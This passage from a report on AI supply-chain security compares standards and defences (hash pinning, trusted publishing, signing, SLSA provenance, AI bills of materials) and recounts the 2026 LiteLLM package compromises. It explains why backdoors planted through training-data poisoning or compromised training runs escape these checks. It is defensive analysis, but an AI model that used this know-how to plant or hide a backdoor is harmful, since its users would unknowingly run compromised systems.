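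The longest list is the AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in July 2025. Its 243 control objectives include some on scanning model files, checking their integrity and signing them. A company can assess itself against the matrix and publish the result, but it still decides how to meet each objective, much as a SOC 2 supplier does. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* also recommends pinning and tests of a model's behaviour.

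### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a final European standard, which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt. It uses "shall" for most of its provisions and states who is mainly responsible for each principle. The retailer would count as a "developer" because it adapts a model, and as a "system operator" because it runs one. But the standard is voluntary, and it is not one of the harmonised standards that would give a provider a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

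Some of its supply-chain provisions are as loose as those in the governance texts. It requires developers and operators to "follow secure software supply chain processes", for example, without specifying which ones. An operator that uses a poorly documented or secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add mitigating controls. Operators may consider cost when choosing controls.

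Other provisions of the standard are more precise. Developers must release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available, so that recipients can verify the components. An assessor can confirm in minutes whether a developer has done this. But the standard does not expressly require recipients to compare the hashes. The closest requirement is a general one to have "processes and tools" for tracking and authenticating assets. Developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. An assessor can test this too, although the standard sets no pass mark.

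According to the ETSI standard, developers are likely to discover data poisoning only after training, if at all. The standard therefore requires them to document where public data came from and how they obtained it. The record should include the address of each scraped page and the time of collection, so that developers can check whether their datasets contain the poisoned data after someone reports an attack. The standard has no provisions specific to agent tools, but it requires that the AI system have only the permissions it needs on other systems, which limits the harm a malicious tool can do.

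| Document | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it | Closest it comes to blocking an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Final | US federal agencies and contractors running systems for them | No installation without an approved signature, if the agency selects CM-14 |
| AI overlays (NIST) | Outline only | Nobody | Provenance and authenticity controls on a list of proposals |
| SP 800-218A | Final | Nobody, unless by contract | Verify acquired models and data before use |
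| Cyber AI Profile (Megas and colleagues) | Preliminary draft | Nobody | References to other lists |
| OWASP lists | Published | Nobody, unless by contract | Hash and signature checks; pinned tools and prompts |
| MITRE ATLAS | Published, with regular updates | Nobody, unless by contract | Hash checks on AI files |
| AI Controls Matrix | Published | Companies that declare they follow it | Integrity checks and signing for models |
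| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Final | Companies that claim to conform | Developers publish hashes; users re-test models |

These documents rely on a few mechanisms. In each mechanism, a verifier compares two things, and the attacks it can stop depend on what those things are.

### Pinning by hash

Pinning relies on hashes, and the common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

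When the retailer's developers choose a version of the gateway, a tool records the hash of that package and of every package it depends on in a file called a lockfile. On each later installation, the installer hashes the files it downloads and stops if any hash differs from the one in the lockfile. Pinning only the version number is weaker, because the registry could supply a different file under the same number. The same method works for model files, datasets, container images and any agent tool that the retailer runs on its own machines.

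Pinning protects against an attacker who hijacks a component after the retailer has chosen it. If the attacker releases a malicious version of the gateway, the retailer's servers will keep installing the old one. Pinning also protects against someone who swaps a file on a registry or mirror.

Pinning a file's hash doesn't help if the file was already bad when the developers pinned it. Somebody who mistypes a name and installs a lookalike package will pin the lookalike. Every update carries the same risk, because the tool replaces the old hash with the new one, and the retailer eventually has to update to get security fixes.

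The retailer also cannot pin software it never downloads. If an agent tool runs on its maker's server, the retailer can hash the tool's description but not its code. Hosted models have the same problem. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no earlier version for customers to return to. Some providers now offer dated versions, but customers still have no file to check against a hash.

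Cesarano and Monperrus want a lockfile for the whole AI system that records which adapter belongs to which base model, which search index belongs to which model, and which prompts the developers tested with them. No package manager currently enforces these pairings. They consider hosted models the hardest case because only the provider controls the versions.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing protects an earlier step, the upload to the registry. Traditionally, a maintainer stores a publishing token in the build pipeline, and anyone who steals it can use it from anywhere until somebody revokes it.

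With trusted publishing, the maintainer registers a particular code repository and build workflow with PyPI. When the workflow runs, the platform that hosts it issues a signed statement identifying the repository and workflow. If the signature is valid and the details match those registered, PyPI gives the workflow a token that expires after 15 minutes, so there is no permanent secret for an attacker to steal.

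The registry makes this comparison, so the retailer can't switch it on and can at best prefer packages whose maintainers use trusted publishing. Trusted publishing stops attackers who rely on stealing a long-lived token, as long as the maintainer also deletes any old tokens, which continue to work on PyPI. It doesn't stop an attacker who can change the code in the repository or run commands inside the approved workflow, because the resulting release still comes from the registered source. It also doesn't stop lookalike packages, because an attacker can set up trusted publishing for their own package.

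### Signing packages and model files

A publisher signs a file by combining the file's hash with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made from that exact file with that private key. Sigstore, a widely used free service, means publishers don't have to protect keys for years. It issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and names an identity, such as an email address or a build workflow, and it records the signature in a public log.

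The verifier has to check that the signature matches the file and that the signer's identity is the one it expected. People can easily forget the second check. If the retailer accepts any valid signature, it will accept an attacker's, because attackers can sign files too.

A model usually consists of many files, so the model-signing specification that the Open Source Security Foundation released in 2025 specifies a signature over a list of all their hashes. If someone replaces the tokenizer, verification fails even if the weights are unchanged.

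If an attacker breaks into a mirror and replaces a signed model with a version that carries malicious code, the signature check fails. The check also exposes an impostor who uploads a model under a well-known laboratory's name, provided the retailer knows which identity the laboratory signs with. Signing does not stop a malicious publisher or an attacker who controls the signing pipeline.

The weights of the retailer's open model are a copy compressed by a stranger. Compression changes the file, so the original maker's signature no longer applies. The retailer would have only the stranger's signature, if there is one.

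### Provenance attestations and the SLSA levels

A signature identifies who released a file. A provenance attestation adds a signed record of how the file was made, which names the file's hash, the source code and the system that built it. SLSA, a specification now under the Open Source Security Foundation, defines what this record must contain and ranks builds by how hard the record is to forge.

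- Build Level 0: there is no provenance.
- Build Level 1: provenance exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to fake.
- Build Level 2: a hosted build service, not a developer's laptop, creates and signs the provenance.
- Build Level 3: the build service also isolates each build from the others and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the build's own commands.

The retailer's installer checks the record's signature and compares the hash in the record with the hash of the downloaded file. It then checks that the retailer trusts the builder and that the source is the gateway's expected repository. A version that an attacker built on their own computer and uploaded with a stolen token fails the last two checks, even though it is on the official registry under the official name.

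If the attacker instead puts malicious code into the repository, every check passes, because the build service built what it found there. The same is true if the attacker tampers with a tool that the build uses. Level 3 makes the build record much harder to forge, but an accurate record doesn't make a malicious build safe. The LiteLLM compromise of early 2026 was an attack of this kind, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. SLSA has separate source levels for the repository, and the highest requires a second person to review changes.

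The record of inputs may also be incomplete, because SLSA has a field for the dependencies that a build used but requires only a best effort to complete it, even at Level 3. The field can list several parents for an AI model, including models from different organisations. Cesarano and Monperrus are therefore wrong, I think, to argue that SLSA can't represent such ancestry. But the record depends on each organisation filling in the field, and it is hard to tell when one has left a parent out.

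### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, so it does not stop attacks by itself. The two main formats are CycloneDX, maintained by OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. An entry typically gives a component's name, version, supplier and hash, and can also list the datasets used to build a model.

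When a researcher announces that a certain version of the gateway is malicious, the retailer searches its lists for that version and knows within minutes which servers to isolate. Without the lists, its staff would have to inspect every machine. An organisation can also use its lists to block the deployment of any system that contains a component it has banned, but this works only against components that somebody has already identified as bad.

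A bill of materials can be wrong, and an attacker who controls the build can write a false one. OWASP therefore recommends signing it. Spring, in the trade publication SC Media, describes bills of materials, signed adapters and similar fixes as modest changes that offer "visibility, traceability, and confidence" that nobody has already compromised the model. The claims about visibility and traceability are fair, but a list and a signature cannot provide confidence that the model is clean.

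### Why trained models are a harder case

Ordinary software has a strong defence against tampering during the build. If a project's builds are reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An independent group can therefore rebuild the gateway and compare its hash with that of the official file. If the hashes differ, something interfered with one of the two builds.

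Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this doesn't work for trained models. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors working in parallel add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the tiny differences compound over millions of training steps. Two untampered runs with the same code and data therefore produce different weights.

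Suppose an attacker breaks into a laboratory's training cluster and makes it produce a model with a backdoor. The laboratory signs the model and issues a provenance attestation, and both are valid. A suspicious outsider repeats the training on clean machines and gets a different hash, but the hash would have differed even without the attack. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto, a related format for such records, leave the gap open and "relocate it". The customer now has to trust whoever vouches for the file instead of the file itself.

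The premise that training cannot be repeated exactly is somewhat overstated. The main training software has settings that make runs repeatable on identical hardware. These settings slow training but are practical for a small model, so the retailer could probably repeat its own fine-tuning exactly. The premise does hold for the largest models, which take thousands of processors and a great deal of money to train. Even if those runs were repeatable, hardly anyone outside the laboratory could afford to check them.

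Repeatable training would also fail to expose the more troublesome attack. If the attacker planted bad examples in a public dataset, repeating the training exactly would reproduce the backdoor, and the hashes would match. Rebuilding ordinary software helps because people can also read its source code, but nobody can read a training set of billions of documents, and reading the weights would not reveal what they do. A valid signature on a model therefore shows who released it and that nobody has changed it since, but not how it behaves.

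Cesarano and Monperrus suggest three partial remedies. The most practical is to split the process into steps. Preparing the data, converting file formats and compressing the weights normally give the same output every time, so outsiders can check them by hash, and only the training step has to be taken on trust. The second is to work out how much honest training runs vary, so that a checker can look for results outside that range. The third is to use secure hardware that produces evidence of what it ran. Cesarano and Monperrus consider the second and third promising but not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs.

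Splitting the process into steps would help the retailer straight away. It could download the original weights, check the maker's signature and compress the weights itself, removing the stranger from its supply chain.

### What signing still does for models

Defenders of signing can accept all of this and still recommend it. Poisoning a laboratory's training run takes access or patience, whereas an attacker can upload an altered copy of a popular model to a public registry in an afternoon. Customers can detect the altered copy if they check signatures against the right identity. Signing also means that they have to trust only the organisation that made the model, rather than everyone who handled the file.

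Signatures and hashes also help after an attack. If a laboratory discovers that one of its models has a backdoor, it can publish the file's hash, and every customer can check whether it ran that exact file. ETSI's rule on documenting public data lets developers make the same kind of check on the public data they used. Tracing is harder when customers have modified the model, because a fine-tuned copy has a new hash. The retailer could trace its own copy only if it had recorded which model it started from, which is a good reason to keep a bill of materials.

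The disagreement is therefore more about how attackers will reach models than about what signatures prove. Signing removes much of the risk if attackers mostly substitute files, but it will do little more than identify the victims afterwards if they mostly poison data or weights before release.

The table below assumes that someone has enabled each check and set its expected values. None of the mechanisms listed stops poisoning that took place before the developer released the model.

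| Kind of attack | Pinning by hash | Trusted publishing | Signing | Provenance attestation (SLSA) | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or hijacked packages | Stops later bad versions, but not a bad first choice or update | Stops releases with a stolen long-lived token, but not lookalikes | Stops swapped files and unexpected signers | Stops files built from the wrong source or by the wrong builder | Finds affected machines afterwards |
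| Malicious model files | Stops a later swap | No effect unless the registry supports it | Stops altered copies, but not a malicious maker | Shows how the maker packaged the file, if a record exists | Finds affected systems afterwards |
| Poisoned data or weights | Stops a later swap | No effect | Stops changes after release only | Records the training run, but not the model's behaviour | Finds models that used the data, if listed |
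| Malicious agent tools | Stops changes to installed tools and pinned descriptions, but not to remote code | Same as for packages, if the tool is a package | Stops swapped tools, but not a malicious maker | Same as for packages, if the tool is a package | Finds systems that use the tool |
| Hijacked build or release pipelines | Protects until the next update | Stops theft of stored tokens, but not commands run inside the workflow | No effect if the pipeline signs the release | Stops releases made outside the pipeline, but not bad builds inside it | Finds affected machines afterwards |

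## Expert studies of what the frameworks leave out

A single reader may find a standard vague only because they are a harsh judge. Coverage studies reduce this risk by having experts compare a framework's text with a list of threats and mark what it leaves out. Two recent studies of AI governance appear to contradict each other. A 2025 study reports that three AI frameworks leave most of the serious risks unaddressed, while a July 2026 study rates supply-chain exposure among the best-covered problems. The 2025 study borrowed its method from an earlier audit of ordinary security standards, which is the clearest example of how the method works.

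### Auditing standards as if everyone obeyed them

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) audited three US standards to find the security problems that would remain in an organisation that followed a standard perfectly and did nothing else. The standards were the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax data, the payment card industry's standard (PCI DSS), and one of the security standards for the electric grid. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security took part. At least three of them read each standard line by line and logged every passage that could leave a compliant organisation insecure.

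All four compliance experts who advised the researchers had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists, even though NIST has long insisted that its guidance is not a checklist. This weakens any objection from standards bodies that nobody should read their documents so literally.

The researchers logged 148 problems, 81 of them in the tax rules, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the grid standard. They rated three as extremely high risk and 25 as high. Some of the problems have close parallels in AI supply chains. The tax rules require an inventory of devices but not a check against the devices the organisation should have, so a rogue machine could be listed as legitimate. An AI bill of materials generated automatically during a build has the same weakness, because it would list a hijacked package just as it would a genuine one. The card standard relied on antivirus software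 to stop malware, and the researchers recommended also blocking any program not on an approved list.

A few rules made security worse. The tax rules forced people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write passwords down. The card standard had extra audit checks for companies that used automated monitoring, so a company could avoid those checks by not using it. Comparing the standards with a list of threats would probably have missed both problems, because they come from rules the standards contain rather than from missing ones.

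The four experts then judged 49 of the 148 problems, a sample weighted towards the serious ones. They confirmed 36, meaning that they had seen the problem or its consequences at work, called ten plausible and rejected three. Two New York City officials confirmed 17 of 20 problems in the tax rules, and the card expert confirmed 18 of 20, but the grid expert confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible. He had helped to write the grid standards, which may have made him lenient towards them. He also fairly pointed out that the researchers had read only one document from a family of standards, and that the others help to close its gaps.

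The card industry's council adopted the researchers' recommendation on separating networks in the next version of its standard, but the tax authority sent only automated replies to nine attempts at contact.

### Three AI frameworks, line by line

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and two European documents. One is the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The other is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist that an EU expert group wrote for organisations to assess themselves.

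The team recruited five researchers, who read the texts independently. They logged a "security concern" wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken security, and dropped any they could not agree on. Four outside experts reviewed a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the serious ones, and the team kept those that at least three experts accepted.

The audit produced 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The researchers sorted these by root cause, using Stevens and colleagues' four categories: vulnerable data, unenforceable controls, processes with missing steps, and ambiguous wording. Missing steps were the most common cause in the NIST framework (32 concerns) and in ALTAI (19).

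Several of the NIST concerns are about suppliers. For example, the framework does not define when a third-party component "exceeds risk tolerances", so the furniture retailer would have no set threshold for dropping its gateway. An appendix to *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the ICO toolkit pays minimal attention to third-party risk, ALTAI has no specific guidelines for third-party audits, and the NIST framework has no detailed protocols for third-party risk. The NIST finding is consistent with the wording of the framework's supplier outcomes. The paper does not count how many of the 136 concerns involve suppliers.

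### What the four indices measure

Madhavan and colleagues converted these judgements into a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4 for each concern, then multiplied the two to get a risk score. A concern rated "likely" (4) and "critical" (3) therefore scores 12 out of a possible 20. Four indices summarise the scores for each framework.

| Index | Calculation | NIST | ICO | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
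| Risk Severity Index | Average risk score of all concerns | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Each cause's share of the total risk score, here averaged over the causes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | For each cause, its share of the concerns times its share of the total risk score, added up | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Share of concerns rated high or extremely high | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |

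The Risk Severity Index is a plain average, so it falls when auditors find additional trivial flaws. It also counts a full data breach as exactly twice as bad as a partial one, because the scale scores them 4 and 2.

The averaged Root Cause Vulnerability Score contains no information about security. The shares of all the causes must add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. The auditors found four causes each in the NIST framework and the ICO toolkit, which gives 0.25, and three in ALTAI, which gives 0.33.

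The Attack Vector Potential Index is the one behind the claim that ALTAI has the "highest vulnerability to attack vectors", and it is possible to rework it by hand. ALTAI's 28 concerns comprise 19 with missing steps, five with ambiguous wording and four with vulnerable data. The paper does not print the total risk score for each cause, but a cause's share of the concerns is a reasonable substitute for its share of the risk. The formula then gives:

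(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.460 + 0.032 + 0.020 = 0.51

This matches the published figure, as do the shortcut's results for NIST (0.29) and the ICO toolkit (0.30). The index therefore mainly measures how concentrated a framework's concerns are in one cause, much as economists measure market concentration. A framework with one trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result, while one with 400 grave concerns spread evenly over four causes would score 0.25. ALTAI's 0.51 means only that about two-thirds of its concerns have the same cause.

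The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage has a misleading name. It is the share of the problems logged by auditors that they rated high or extremely high. According to the paper's abstract, the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed", but the auditors logged only problems, so every concern on their list is unaddressed. The percentage cannot show how much of the threat a framework covers, because the auditors did not count the risks that the framework handles well.

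The percentages also don't match the paper's own counts. The auditors rated 19 of the ICO toolkit's 30 concerns high or extremely high, which is 63%, not the reported 80%. The counts are 49 of 78 for NIST (63%) and 17 of 28 for ALTAI (61%), so the frameworks differ little. One table in the paper swaps the NIST and ALTAI rows, but the running text makes clear which is which. The discussion section gives another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

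The paper's two definitions of "high" may explain part of this. The formula counts a concern as high if it is likely and moderately severe, but the risk matrix in the appendix rates the same combination medium. Four or five such concerns per framework would be enough to produce the published percentages.

The indices should not influence judgements about supply-chain attacks. The lists of vague passages are more useful because anyone can check them against the frameworks. They support the view that the frameworks do badly on the second question of the sufficiency test, which is whether a requirement is precise enough to test.

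### A study that rates the supply chain well covered

In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) compiled ten reasons from the research literature why adopting AI leads to failures of cybersecurity governance in public bodies, then looked for these problems in the frameworks. They include staff using AI tools without approval ("shadow AI"), security teams with more alerts than they can read, and supply-chain exposure.

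They rated five frameworks against each reason: NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, and COBIT, a framework for managing information technology from the professional body ISACA. A rating of "Full" means the framework has explicit operational controls or accountability structures for the problem. "Partial" means it has general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "None" means it has no relevant provision.

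Of the 50 ratings, six are Full, 23 Partial and 21 None. On supply-chain exposure, the Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001 are rated Full and the other three frameworks Partial, which is the best result for any of the ten problems. All five frameworks are rated None on shadow AI.

Some of the supporting references are wrong. To justify the Cybersecurity Framework's Full rating, Salahuddin and colleagues cite outcomes numbered SC.AS-01 and SC.AS-02, but the framework's supply-chain outcomes have the prefix GV.SC. The third outcome they cite, RS.MA-04, concerns escalating incidents. They also credit the AI Risk Management Framework with an "Explain function", although it has only four functions, which they list correctly in the same section. The Cybersecurity Framework does have supply-chain outcomes, so its rating may still be right by their definition. But these errors make it hard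 to rely on their statement that they verified their ratings against each text.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The AI Risk Management Framework is the only document that both teams scored, and they largely agree on its treatment of suppliers. Madhavan and colleagues found that it lacks detailed protocols for third-party risk, and Salahuddin and colleagues rated it Partial. Both Full ratings went to general cybersecurity frameworks that the 2025 audit did not include.

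The two teams also had different threats in mind. Madhavan and colleagues had no written list of threats and relied on their auditors to recognise security problems. For Salahuddin and colleagues, supply-chain exposure mainly means that public bodies use AI through a supplier's cloud platform, so a breach at the supplier becomes a breach at every client. The retailer's hosted model provider fits this description, but its gateway package, open model and public dataset do not, because the retailer downloads them from strangers with whom it has no contract. Even for hosted services, Salahuddin and colleagues warn that the supplier controls in ISO/IEC 27001 were meant for buying software and leave gaps when a customer calls a live model over the internet, though they still rate the standard Full.

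The remaining disagreement is about what counts as "covered". Salahuddin and colleagues rate ISO/IEC 27001's general call for processes to manage supplier risk as full coverage, because their definition accepts either an explicit accountability structure or an operational control. The auditors in the 2025 study would probably have recorded the same requirement as a process with missing steps. A "Full" rating therefore does not mean that the requirement would stop a hijacked package.

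### Agent tools

Neither study examines the tools that AI agents call. The audit published in 2025 finished in May 2024, six months before Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which the retailer's chatbot uses to reach its order database. The ten problems in the public-sector comparison include staff adopting AI tools without permission, but not approved tools whose descriptions mislead the model.

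A coverage study of agent systems would need a more specific list, such as the 14 agent-tool threats in Cisco's framework. ETSI's standard and NIST's outline of an overlay for agents would probably cover that list poorly. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, lists task alignment, limits on what an agent may execute, and communication between agents as challenges that good AI security standards "should additionally address".

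### Who did the coding, and how far they agreed

Both line-by-line audits measure agreement between readers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. Stevens and colleagues got 0.815 for the tax rules, 0.801 for the grid standard and 0.797 for the card standard. Madhavan and colleagues report between 0.84 and 0.90.

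These figures are good, but they measure only whether readers flagged the same passages. People with similar training tend to agree that a word like "appropriate" is vague, but their agreement does not show that the vagueness is dangerous. The figures also do not cover the probability and severity ratings, which the researchers settled by discussion. The Risk Severity Index and the Compliance-Security Gap Percentage depend entirely on those two ratings.

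Stevens and colleagues compared their own ratings with those of the outside experts. The researchers thought the problems in the tax rules and the grid standard significantly more likely to cause trouble than the experts did. The payment card expert, however, rated the problems more severe than the researchers had, because breaches of card data are so expensive. If experienced assessors differ this much, an index calculated to two decimal places is more precise than the ratings justify. The 2025 paper contains no such comparison, although its survey asked the experts to rate both likelihood and severity. It describes its four outside experts as coming from industry, but its table lists one as an academic.

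The public-sector comparison has no agreement figure. Salahuddin and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own analytical judgements, made without a formal coding process, and plan to interview experts next.

### Scoring documents that were not written for security

ALTAI covers trustworthy AI in general and the ICO toolkit covers data protection, so a critic could fairly object to marking them down for weak security. Madhavan and colleagues accept that the documents may do their intended jobs well. They criticise organisations that use them as security guides and assume that compliance protects them. The audit is a fair test of that assumption, though the paper offers little evidence of how many organisations make it.

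The audit is less fair in what it counts as a security concern. The problems it lists in ALTAI include users who can't tell whether they are talking to a machine, doctors who rely too heavily on AI, and the lack of a consistent definition of fairness. In the ICO toolkit, the auditors objected to a requirement that information be "easily accessible and easy to understand". These may be real weaknesses, but it is hard to see how an attacker would exploit them, and they inflate the total of 136.

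A document's length also affects its total number of concerns, because a longer text gives auditors more to criticise. Madhavan and colleagues attribute the NIST framework's high total to its broader coverage. Length complicates the earlier audit too. Stevens and colleagues judged the grid standard the strongest of the three they audited, and it had the fewest problems, but it has only 79 controls. The card standard had 46 problems in 851 controls, a much lower rate than the grid standard's.

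### From a gap in the text to an incident

A coverage study can show that a requirement is missing but not that its absence led to an attack. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate their concerns with real incidents, which may give the impression that the missing requirements led to them. For the NIST framework, the examples include the theft of customer data from the insurer Anthem in 2015, a leak at the internet company Cloudflare in 2017, and the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in a software company's official updates. NIST published the framework in January 2023, so none of these organisations could have been following it at the time.

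Many organisations also do more than a standard requires, so a list of gaps in its text overstates the gaps in practice at careful organisations. The New York officials rejected two of the findings about the tax rules because the city already had safeguards that the rules do not mention. The city also had a board that reviews every request to change a system, including requests to install software. A follow-up study, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), examines how providers of essential services add their own measures where they believe the mandatory programmes fall short.

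The list of gaps may be too short for others. Neither line-by-line audit could catch problems that all its readers overlooked, and both assumed that organisations carry out every requirement perfectly. Whether a particular gap mattered in an actual attack depends on how the attacker got in, which controls the victim had switched on, and whether the missing control would have blocked that route.

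## Incident reports: the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python program that lets an application call more than a hundred language models through one interface. A company can build it into its own code or run it as a model gateway, like the one in front of the furniture retailer's chatbot. In March and again in October 2026, attackers put malicious versions of it on PyPI. Both cases are unusually well documented because the company behind LiteLLM published detailed accounts and several security firms independently analyzed the malware. The company rebuilt its release process after the March attack, and the October attack went through the new process.

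### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM can store its users' provider keys in a database, so whoever reads the database can run up bills with all the providers at once. The same machine often also holds cloud logins and database passwords.

After the October attack, the cloud security firm Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours to find out which AI models they gave access to, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts.

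LiteLLM is also widely installed. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports 92 million downloads a month from PyPI and lists NVIDIA, Netflix, AT&T and Okta among the users. Some people run LiteLLM without having chosen it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers install it as a dependency. The retailer could replace its gateway with a competing product and still have LiteLLM on a server.

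### March: a poisoned security scanner

The March attack began at Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that Aqua Security maintains and that many projects run automatically during their builds. A criminal group known as TeamPCP got into Trivy's release process, apparently because Aqua had not replaced all its credentials after an earlier break-in. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives the sequence. On 19 March the group moved the version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to a malicious release. A tag is a label that a maintainer can move from one version of the code to another, so projects whose build files referred to the add-on by tag received the attackers' code without changing anything themselves. On 23 March the group used the same infrastructure against KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx.

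TeamPCP seems to have chosen scanners deliberately. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs, who counted five software ecosystems in the month-long campaign and pointed out that tools like Trivy run in places likely to contain valuable credentials.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, attribute the credential theft to three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build pipeline. The pipeline fetched the scanner Trivy without a pinned version, so it picked up the malicious release. All its steps shared one environment on the build service CircleCI, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. The publishing credentials, including the one for PyPI, were stored in that environment as permanent secrets. Snyk places the theft on GitHub's build service rather than CircleCI, but both accounts include the unpinned scanner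 and the stolen PyPI credential.

An auditor who asked LiteLLM for evidence of vulnerability scanning that week would have found plenty, because the scans ran as intended. The attackers obtained the token through one of those scans.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published version 1.82.7, followed shortly by 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they appear to have bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages straight to PyPI. This fits with Endor Labs' finding that the malicious code was absent from the project's source on GitHub. In 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded the gateway's main file. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes whenever it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. Trend Micro reports that the malware first collected credentials, then tried to spread through clusters of servers, and finally installed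 a backdoor that could run further code.

Cesarano and Monperrus treat the LiteLLM case as an example of a hijacked pipeline that produces valid signatures, a description that fits the October compromise much better than the March one. In March, according to the company, the pipeline leaked a token but did not build the malicious packages, which were uploaded directly. Checking provenance against the expected builder would have exposed them, if the project had issued provenance records and users had refused packages without one.

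### How long the March packages were available, and how many organisations they reached

Published exposure times for the March compromise range from 40 minutes to five and a half hours. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined the packages. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the quarantine at around 11:25 UTC, for an exposure of about 45 minutes. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* counts about five and a half hours, up to the deletion of the files at around 16:00. The shorter figures better reflect how long an ordinary installation could fetch the malware. LiteLLM uses 16:00 as a sensibly cautious cut-off when it tells users which installations to check.

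Estimates of the number of victims came months later. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that nearly 2,500 organisations were exposed. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines.

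These figures are reconstructed from stolen data and are not counts of confirmed break-ins. A company's domain can appear in such an archive because a contractor had a login for one of its systems, or because an employee's email address was in a settings file. Hudson Rock counted domains, and one organisation can own several. The close agreement between the two firms' figures would also be weaker evidence if both firms worked from the same archive.

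The order of magnitude is believable, though. ITPro put LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month in March, or about 130,000 an hour on average. At that rate, there would be nearly 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes. Many of these would have been requests for older versions, but even a small share could reach a couple of thousand organisations.

The attack did not affect users who had pinned an earlier version or users of LiteLLM's official container image. The image was safe because it pins its dependencies and did not pull the package from PyPI during the attack.

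### What LiteLLM changed between the attacks

LiteLLM paused new releases, replaced its publishing keys and maintainer accounts, and hired the Google-owned forensic firm Mandiant. It compared its recent releases with the source code, then published hashes for the clean ones. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline.

The new pipeline addressed all three causes Dholakia and Jaff had named. LiteLLM ran scans and tests in isolated environments, so a poisoned scanner could no longer read publishing credentials. It moved the release step into a separate repository. It switched to trusted publishing, which replaces the permanent PyPI token with short-lived ones, and began signing its container images. It also pinned the add-ons in its GitHub builds and planned a waiting period before upgrading to new versions of third-party packages.

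Releases also needed two approvals in practice. An authorised engineer started the release, and a special account, usable only on one device in the company's office, approved it. When LiteLLM announced the new pipeline, it had not yet added provenance attestations but planned to.

All this went well beyond the wording of ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

In another supply-chain attack in May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI, including the official package of the French AI company Mistral. The attack did not affect LiteLLM, which calls Mistral's service directly over the internet instead of installing its package.

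### October: one leaked key

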